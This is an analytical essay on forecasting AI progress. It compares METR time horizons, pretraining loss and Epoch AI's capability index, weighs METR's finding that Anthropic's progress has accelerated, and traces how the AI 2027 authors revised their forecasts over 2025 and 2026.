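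The two kinds of data may also measure human time differently. METR times newcomers, while a company would probably estimate how long its own researchers need. If METR's engineers are typical and insiders are 5 to 18 times faster, this difference alone would reduce a ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7. The gap in levels is therefore weaker evidence against METR's chart than Naam's title suggests. The company figures are still the better guide to how much work an agent can take over from an experienced employee.

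A difference in growth rates would matter more, because the gap would keep widening. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. But OpenAI's success rate on two- to four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5, the horizon doubled every 3.8 months, close to METR's latest rate. Both comparisons cover only a few months at one company, and researchers may have handed over harder work as the models improved.

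## Text-prediction loss and combined capability scores

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published how well their models predict text. OpenAI's text-prediction curve was nearly flat from 2023 to late 2025, while the same models climbed steadily on indexes that combine many benchmarks. A forecaster would have expected progress to stall if they extended the text-prediction curve, but to continue if they extended an index.

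### Pretraining loss

Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. They call this stage pretraining. The loss measures how badly the model then predicts text it has not seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the test and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token in position *i*. Perplexity expresses the same information on another scale. In an example from the glossary of the company ZeroEntropy, a perplexity of 8 corresponds to a loss of 2.08. On average, the model's uncertainty is then equal to that of a choice between eight equally likely tokens.

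In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. He thinks most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

Loss is unusually easy to forecast because it falls smoothly as models get larger and are trained on more text. Ho and colleagues' 2024 formula for language models is one description of this pattern. Suppose a small model's loss is 1.0 above the lowest level any model could reach, and each doubling of compute cuts this excess by 5%. After ten doublings, which is about 1,000 times the compute, the excess is about 0.6. A developer can measure the 5% rate on small models and use it to predict the loss of a model trained with 1,000 times the compute.

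Benchmark scores are less regular than loss. If a larger model raises the probability of a right answer from 1% to 2%, its loss falls, but its score may stay at zero. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 on two scales

Pachocki's curve starts with GPT-3.5. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. It was far lower by GPT-6.2, and lower still for an unreleased model.

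Loss depends only on pretraining, so it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan illustrated this by comparing the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index. The last column of the table adds their scores on Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Released | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
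| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores about 15 points higher. o3 also scores higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where three versions of Claude Sonnet released over eight months had nearly equal loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

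When GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, only an OpenAI employee could have extended both lines, because OpenAI had not yet published its losses. The loss line implied that the next models would be about as capable as GPT-4. This forecast was wrong even about loss, which soon began to fall.

The index gave a much better forecast. On Epoch AI's scale, OpenAI's models rose from 126 with GPT-4 to 152 with GPT-5.2, or 9.5 points a year. At that pace, OpenAI would reach 166 in mid-2027. A line starting from GPT-4o rises 15 points a year and reaches 166 in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and was in use by September 2026, so the first forecast was about nine months late and the second about two months late.

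The flat stretch in the loss curve may be partly an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the curve hides some improvement. OpenAI also used only a small amount of test text. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that this text was computer code, which newer models see more of in training.

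Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked Ord's objection on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It made little difference whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other material. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. The 95% interval for that share is 35% to 75%.

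Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, a forecaster who tracks only loss misses roughly half of current progress, and would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

### How an index puts models on one scale

No single benchmark can cover the years from GPT-4 to GPT-6, because the old ones saturate and the early models score near zero on the new ones. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from the design of school and intelligence tests. It assumes that

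$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)$$

where *s* is the share of a benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly, *C* the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. This is the S-curve that forecasters fit to benchmark scores, with capability in place of time.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.2. A model that scores 27% on it has a capability score of 135, five points below the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 88% has a capability score of 150, ten points above it. If the model at 150 scores only 27% on a new benchmark with the same α, the new benchmark has a difficulty of 155. A later model that scores 88% on the new benchmark gets a capability score of 165, even if nobody tests it on the old one.

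In practice a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and values of α together. Lewis counts about 200 models and 50 benchmarks in Epoch AI's data, with most models tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. The size of a point is a convention. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but an earlier version of its scale gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7. (Ho and colleagues used a score of this kind to estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency.)

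Scores are much less certain for older models. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a range of 115 to 133, compared with 149 to 157 for GPT-5.2. The choice of benchmarks can also change which model ranks first. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the overall index but trailed it by three on software engineering. At the 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the best models, three points is about two months of progress.

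According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic calculates its own version of the index that also includes internal benchmarks. Anthropic can therefore score models it has not released.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team studied internal test results, training compute, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

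Most of the public evidence is Anthropic's index. On that index, the company's models gained about 29 points a year from October 2025, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15. The ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficult the benchmarks are, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

The next table shows how long Anthropic would take to gain 26 points, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on Epoch AI's index, if the earlier rate was 15 points a year.

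| Estimate | Ratio | Points per year | Months to gain 26 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in pace | 1.0 | 15 | 21 |
| METR's lowest | 1.1 | 16.5 | 19 |
| With other companies' models | 1.4 | 21 | 15 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 29 | 11 |
| METR's highest | 2.9 | 44 | 7 |

The gap between the lowest and highest estimates is a year, for a wait of less than two years.

A change in slope is harder to establish than a slope. Suppose a company releases 12 models at even intervals over two years, and each score is typically off by three points. A single line fitted to all 12 has a typical error of about 1.4 points a year. To look for a change halfway, an analyst fits one line to the first six models and another to the last six. Each of these lines has an error of about 3.9 points a year, because it uses half as many models and covers half as much time, so there is less growth to measure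 against the same noise. The difference between the two slopes has an error of about 5.6 points a year, four times that of the single line.

With errors of that size, a change from 15 to 29 points a year would stand out fairly clearly, because it is 2.5 times the typical error. A change from 15 to 21, the ratio of 1.4, could easily be chance. This assumes that the analyst chose the date of the change in advance and that errors in different scores are unrelated. But an analyst who tries many dates will find some apparent change, and a new set of benchmarks can shift the scores of all recent models together.

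A one-off jump can also look like a steeper slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos, its largest model family, arrived. He thinks the internal models rule that out, and reports that adding the recent ones raised the ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data well.

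A jump in scores brings every later date forward by the same number of months, while a steeper slope brings distant dates forward more than near ones. If part of the recent gain was a jump, a forecaster who extrapolates at 29 points a year will predict dates that are too early.

nostalgebraist raises a different doubt, about what the change means for the industry. OpenAI's speed-up and Anthropic's came at different times, so the pace of the best models overall didn't double twice. OpenAI set that pace after its own speed-up, and Anthropic later overtook it. This fits the lower ratio of 1.4 when METR included other companies. It also weakens the case that AI research assistants caused Anthropic's speed-up, since nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's.

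METR had stronger evidence than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of it, saying the information could help other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can therefore confirm that the index rose faster, but has to rely on METR's judgement about why.

### Lewis's argument about units

Lewis argues that a forecaster can't say AI is accelerating without a scale that has equal steps, and that AI capability has no such scale. Temperature does, since going from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as going from 20°C to 30°C. Someone who gets six questions right on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but isn't 50% better. Nobody knows how success on the test converts into the ability people care about.

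He makes the same objection to each of the usual measures. Loss has exact units, but so does human reaction time, and a person who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as clever. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the time horizon of Opus 4.5, so if minutes measured capability, that one update would be a bigger advance than all of AI's earlier history. Elo ratings in chess avoid this problem because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning games.

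The S-curve in Epoch AI's formula determines the distances between scores on its index. In the example with an α of 0.2, going from 27% to 50% adds five points and going from 50% to 88% adds ten. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would give different distances. Lewis concedes that this matters little for the general picture, since the two series have a correlation of about 0.97 when he replaces each model's score with its rank.

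He is more worried that researchers write benchmarks to suit the models of the day. Many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, around the time reasoning models did. By his calculation, these tests separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The formula has a term for sharpness, but it can correct for the difference only if every benchmark follows the same S-curve. If they don't, some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could come from using new tests that suit reasoning models.

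METR's task suite also joins two kinds of task, very short software actions and longer projects. Lewis finds that progress speeds up at about the point where models move from one kind to the other. He thinks the time horizon and the index may therefore share a distortion, and that their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The two measures also differ on the size and date of the speed-up, which Epoch AI estimates at 90% in April 2024 on its own index and 40% in October 2024 on METR's time horizon.

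Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and tested them on later data. It found faster progress on three measures, including the index and the time horizon, but a straight line fitted best on a fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Lewis points out that WeirdML is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, so his explanation predicts this result. But the result fits a real but uneven acceleration just as well, because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models.

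Whether growth appears to accelerate depends on the scale. Suppose Anthropic's best model scored 135 in October 2024, 150 a year later and 179 a year after that, which matches METR's two slopes. Annual growth on the index nearly doubles, from 15 points to 29. The logarithm of each model's lead over GPT-3.5, which scores 119, ranks the models in the same order but shows no acceleration. The leads are 16, 31 and 60 points, each about 1.9 times the one before, so the logarithm rises by about the same amount each year.

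A forecaster who extends the latest slope on the index expects a score of 208 in October 2027. One who extends the logarithm of the index expects 235 by then, and expects the index to reach 208 about five months earlier. Extending the trend on the scale that shows no acceleration therefore gives a forecast of faster progress. For predicting a date, the scale on which the forecaster draws a straight line matters more than whether anyone calls the past an acceleration.

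### Using the measures anyway

Lewis's argument still allows forecasts of the index itself, or of when a new model will reach a given level on it. The line from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 reached GPT-6 Astra's score only two months late, regardless of how much capability a point represents. The argument is stronger against rules and forecasts that depend on the ratio of two slopes, because a nonlinear change to the scale changes that ratio.

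Anthropic's safety policy has such a rule. Its threshold is crossed when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic had said only that it might cross it imminently. METR's ratio of 1.9 is close enough to 2 that another reasonable analysis of the same benchmarks could put Anthropic on either side of the threshold.

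A rule can still work with arbitrary units if everyone agrees on the scale beforehand and nobody changes it. But companies and researchers keep adding benchmarks, so a ratio between this year's slope and last year's partly compares two different sets of tests. Forecasts based on that ratio are even less reliable. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's report led many people to forecast earlier dates.

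Pachocki proposed a similar use of loss, in which companies would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objected that a company can change its loss by altering its training or the format of the test, and that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the companies' loss trends but not their levels. If Ivanov's result holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the pace of progress.

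Revenue does have equal units, since every dollar is worth the same. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and at a rate of 8x a year in the first part of 2026. Throughout, OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x. Combined growth can rise without either company speeding up, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total. For example, if OpenAI starts with five times Anthropic's revenue and the two grow 3.5x and 10x every year, their combined revenue grows 4.6x in the first year, 5.9x in the second and 7.5x in the third.

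## AI 2027 and its authors' revised forecasts

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The team chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an explosion in AI capabilities was 2028, and other members of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The team has since revised its forecasts several times, changing the measure, the growth rate and the threshold.

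The forecasts concern four milestones, so a change of date can partly reflect a change of milestone.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | AI does any coding task that the leading company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply |
| Automated coder | The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
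| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The automated coder is slightly easier to achieve than the superhuman coder.

### The model of April 2025

The team used two methods to forecast a superhuman coder. The simpler one extended the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with an 80% success rate. It started from 15 minutes in early 2025, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. The forecasters disagreed about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland set the threshold at ten years of human work, to allow for the differences between METR's tasks and real jobs, while Nikola Jurkovic set it at 1.5 months.

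They gave steady exponential growth a probability of about 40%, and roughly the same to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes *T* months, *n* doublings then take

$$T \times \frac{1 - 0.9^{n}}{0.1} \text{ months}$$

However large *n* becomes, this never exceeds 10*T*. With *T* at 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in late 2028.

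The next table gives the waits for different amounts of acceleration, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. It leaves out any help AI gives to research and the extra months the team allowed for AI to become cheap and fast enough.

| Each doubling takes | Months to 1.5 months of work | Months to 10 years of work | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same time | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% less | 36 | 51 | 90 |
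| 10% less (AI 2027) | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% less | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. With steady growth, that difference adds 28 months to the forecast, but with AI 2027's acceleration it adds only eight. The acceleration therefore made the forecast depend much less on the threshold, which nobody knew how to set, and much more on the 10% figure, for which the team had little evidence.

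### titotal's critique and the authors' response

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the shape of the accelerating curve largely determined the forecast. The simulations varied the first doubling time but always made each doubling exactly 10% shorter than the last. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most common date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. By the formula above, that change delays the ten-year threshold by only about eight months, because all 36 extra doublings must occur before month 45.

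The team replied that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon should have a much longer doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later. I think this answers the nanosecond test, but the date when the curve reaches infinity still depends entirely on the estimates of today's doubling time and how fast it shrinks.

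titotal also showed how little the data could help. He fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted closely. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months of work at that date. The team agreed that many different curves fit the past.

AI 2027's case for acceleration was mostly conceptual. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. Long projects also draw repeatedly on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that learns them for one-month tasks may need to learn little more for two-month tasks. titotal doubted this, because AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from. After considering the critique, the team concluded that it had given acceleration too little weight.

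The critique also found a clear error in how the model calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. Even the "exponential" simulations accelerated, because the model assumed that AI would increasingly speed up research. With Lifland's settings, research started at 1.1 times its normal speed and reached 8.5 times with a superhuman coder. The code interpolated between those two numbers, which gave 3.1 times at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to interpolate the *extra* speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives 1.9 times. titotal noticed the problem by running the model backwards, which implied that research in 2022 had gone at 0.6 times its normal speed, slower than with no AI at all.

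Correcting this error moved the median about nine months later. This correction, fixes suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own together moved the median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. They also cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The team paid both critics $500. Its members had published the model partly to attract such corrections, and argued that a flawed model was better than intuition alone. That's reasonable, but errors in the code and the modelling had made the median forecast more than two years earlier.

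AI 2027 favored its second method, which started with an estimate of when AI would master RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research problems. It fitted an S-curve to the scores, assuming a ceiling of 2.0 and a threshold for mastery of 1.5. titotal pointed out that a ceiling of 1.4 would have given no date, and that the simulations used a range of dates entered by each forecaster instead of the fitted curve. Lifland said the curve had informed those ranges, but they differed from it considerably.

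### The revisions side by side

The next table lists the medians in the order the team published them. Its second row shows the dates the forecasters held after the new model of December 2025.

| Revision | Measure | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Time horizon | Superhuman coder | August 2027 with Lifland's settings (November 2029 after corrections) |
| December 2025 | Time horizon | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 |
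| April 2026 | Time horizon, with new tasks and models | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Time horizon, coding speed-up and revenue | Automated coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

In April 2025, Lifland's own median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030. This differed from the first model's output because he expected the model to have flaws he hadn't found.

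The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced both of the original methods and put the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR simplified the model to eight parameters and got a date of about 2032 for a harder milestone, the automation of 99% of AI research and development.

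### April 2026: a faster trend and a lower threshold

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates earlier after METR revised its tasks and tested new models. Kokotajlo's two main changes to his settings were to shorten the present doubling time from 5.5 months to four and to lower the 80% time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years of work to one.

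A rough calculation can separate the two effects. It assumes that the 80% horizon was one hour in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon implies about that figure if the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons was the same as GPT-5's. The last column also assumes that each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, which was the team's central estimate while it was preparing the December model.

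| Doubling time | Threshold | Date with steady growth | Date with acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | October 2031 | September 2029 |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | January 2031 | June 2029 |
| 4 months | 3 years | March 2030 | September 2028 |
| 4 months | 1 year | September 2029 | July 2028 |

With accelerating growth, the first and last rows come close to Kokotajlo's actual medians of late 2029 and mid-2028. The doubling time matters more than the threshold whether growth is accelerating or steady. With accelerating growth, shortening the doubling time alone moves the forecast about 12 months earlier, and lowering the threshold alone moves it about three months earlier. With steady growth, the shifts are about 19 and nine months.

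The doubling time came from new measurements, but Kokotajlo lowered the threshold on judgement, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The same model's test results had also helped to shorten his doubling time, so one release moved his date twice. This can be justified if Opus 4.6 was more useful than one would expect from its time horizon, but it would be double counting if he was impressed by the same abilities that METR had measured. Lifland cut his doubling time only to 4.5 months, and his median still moved by about a year and a half.

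### Coding speed-up as a trend line

Nobody knew what time horizon corresponded to automated coding, or whether any finite time horizon did. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives to the time horizon in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The one they trusted most was coding speed-up, or how much faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI.

An engineer who gets no help works at 1x. The team therefore subtracts one and assumes that the rest, AI's contribution, grows exponentially. If *U* is the speed-up, then

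$$\text{months to go} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\frac{U_{\text{threshold}} - 1}{U_{\text{today}} - 1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20x. The contribution, which is the speed-up minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives an automated coder in May 2028. The next table shows how the date moves when one setting is changed at a time.

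| Setting changed | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32x, as in the full model | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Speed-up today of 4x | September 2027 |
| Speed-up today of 1.04x | April 2030 |

The team is right that the threshold matters less here, since raising it from 20x to 32x delays the forecast by only four months. The present speed-up is now the weaker assumption, because estimates range from 1.04x to 4x and the choice between them moves the forecast by more than two and a half years. The 1.04x figure is the low end of a METR study, which METR thought was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. The 4x figure is the average from a survey of Anthropic's employees, who probably overestimate the speed-up.

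The doubling time is based on similar evidence. The figure from Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so AI's contribution, the part above 1x, grew twelvefold and doubled roughly every two months. The team lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, a model above Anthropic's usual trend. But the first figure was a median for a group chosen for its heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second was a geometric mean, so some of the rise could come from comparing unlike figures. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

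Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor. METR (2026) illustrates this with a standard economic model in which researchers spend half their time coding. If AI makes them eight times as fast at coding and no faster at anything else, their research output grows by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. AI progress speeds up by less than that, because experiments also need compute.

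### Revenue as a trend line

The other alternative measure is the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. The AI Futures Project found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. It extends that relation until revenue reaches what the forecaster thinks a company with an automated coder would earn. Because the trend is tied to the index rather than calendar time, the forecast changes if data-centre growth slows or AI speeds up research.

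Revenue is easy to measure, but the threshold is again a guess. At Anthropic's recent growth rate of 10x a year, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by a year. The team expected growth to slow to between 5x and 7x a year, and at those rates the same error would move the date by 14 to 17 months. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much compute a company uses for customers rather than research.

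Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him basically the same date, and he took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. Their weighted combination pointed to about December 2027. That is earlier than the date from the simple speed-up formula, because AI's contribution grows faster in the full model as coding nears full automation.

Agreement among the three methods deserves only a little confidence. Each method estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs, but the same model then converts that estimate into a date, so an error in the model's growth rates would affect all three. Each forecaster also chose the settings for all three methods. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had already seen those of the simple speed-up model. Their medians for the automated coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, so the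 choice of forecaster mattered more than the choice of method. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### Grading the scenario's pace

The team also used AI 2027 itself as a trend line. It estimated how fast events were unfolding compared with the scenario, then pushed back the remaining dates in proportion. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 had been about 65% as fast as forecast.

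| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising through 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the scenario had started |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Computing capacity | – | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

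Research speed-up was furthest behind, at about 17% of what the team had predicted for that point, mainly because the team now thought AI had helped less in early 2025 than it had assumed. The second half of the story, in which AI builds better AI, depends on this speed-up. The average of 65% hides how far behind it was, and the measures closer to schedule are weaker evidence of whether AI can automate research.

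Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75%. The team rejected that figure because almost half of the predictions were about compute.

How accurate the time-horizon forecast looked depended on which version was checked. METR's 80% horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, the scenario's date, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph that the team had shared widely. titotal had already objected that no version of the forecasting model had produced that curve, and Lifland agreed after plotting real simulations beside it. Comparing new AI systems with the graph therefore did not test the model's forecast.

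In August the team put the pace at 70% to 90%, or about 75%. Progress may have sped up, but the team had also changed its calculation. It had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions, and it now estimated research speed-up separately for public and internal models. The prediction about public concern over AI was now the furthest off, at least by the survey question the team had chosen. The scenario also has China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, but this did not seem to have happened.

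The team estimates that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring an automated coder in mid-2027, and progress at 60% would bring one in early 2028. This method assumes that the scenario is wrong only about how fast events unfold. Naam estimates that the scenario's 80% horizons were more than 110 times as long as those on OpenAI's and Google's own tasks. Most of the objections to his comparison with METR's trend apply here too, but the gap suggests that AI could be close to the scenario's schedule on public tests and still be behind it inside companies.

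### November 2026

Twelve weeks after the August update, Lifland and colleagues said they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. A superhuman AI researcher must also be able to do all of a project's coding, so Lifland's forecast for automated coding must have become at least two years earlier than the previous date of January 2030.

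The main reason for the update was METR's assessment that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with AI perhaps responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. The team therefore estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7x, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. When the team reproduced the AI 2027 scenario with its current model, progress reached the 1.7x speed-up in about April 2027, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update. This meant that reality was about five months ahead of the scenario.

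In August the team estimated that AI progress was moving at about three-quarters of the scenario's pace. That estimate and the later one, which put progress ahead of the scenario, can both be right, because the August estimate averaged many measures and the later one used only one. But that one measure was closely related to the measure that had earlier been furthest behind.

The team extended several trends to get a date for the superhuman AI researcher.

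| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from a small part of the model's simulations. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November. Keeping only the matching simulations assumes the speed-up was real, although METR itself called the 80% a guess. The date moved later when the team also required a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026.

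Suppose, for illustration, that METR's estimate would come out this high 70% of the time if the true speed-up were at least 1.7x, and 10% of the time if it were lower. Someone who initially saw a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x should then raise it to about 23%. Someone who started at 20%, because the August model may have been wrong, should raise it to about 64%. How much someone should trust the November forecast therefore depends partly on how much they doubted the August one.

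Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the estimate is too high. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them as much as 12 times as fast. He calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that losing 40% of headcount would be as bad as going back to GPT-5.2. He estimates that this implies researchers work 1.3 times as fast with AI, and that overall progress is only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The OpenAI result is good evidence against the polls, but weaker evidence about Anthropic, which may get more from AI than OpenAI does.

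He also objects to the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field. METR studied only AI research, and progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect.

### Sound updating or an unstable method?

The team moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. A forecaster who learns from evidence should sometimes move in each direction, so the reversal isn't a fault in itself. Most of Kokotajlo's move in April 2026 followed from a measured change in the doubling time, and readers could enter their own values in the published model and see the effect. The team also accepted corrections that made its original story look less likely. Todd's finding that most forecasters underestimated recent progress supports the direction of the team's 2026 moves, but not their size.

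A forecaster who has fully absorbed the evidence shouldn't keep revising in the same direction, so three moves in a row towards earlier dates are another concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks people who revised their dates after METR's report were making up for updates they had missed months earlier. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time for coding speed-up, which was longer than the surveys implied, is consistent with that explanation. Tadepalli instead thinks people were now updating too quickly, and more readily towards early dates than late ones.

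The best argument that the method is unstable is that its dates moved without any news about AI. Corrections to the first model moved the date by 27 months with Lifland's settings, and the December 2025 model added three to five years to the original dates, largely because it made a different assumption about research speed-up. Both changes were larger than the one in April 2026, which followed a few months of new models and test results. A forecaster whose model can change that much should publish a wide range, as Lifland did. His August range for an automated coder spanned more than 40 years, so its median was not a precise prediction.

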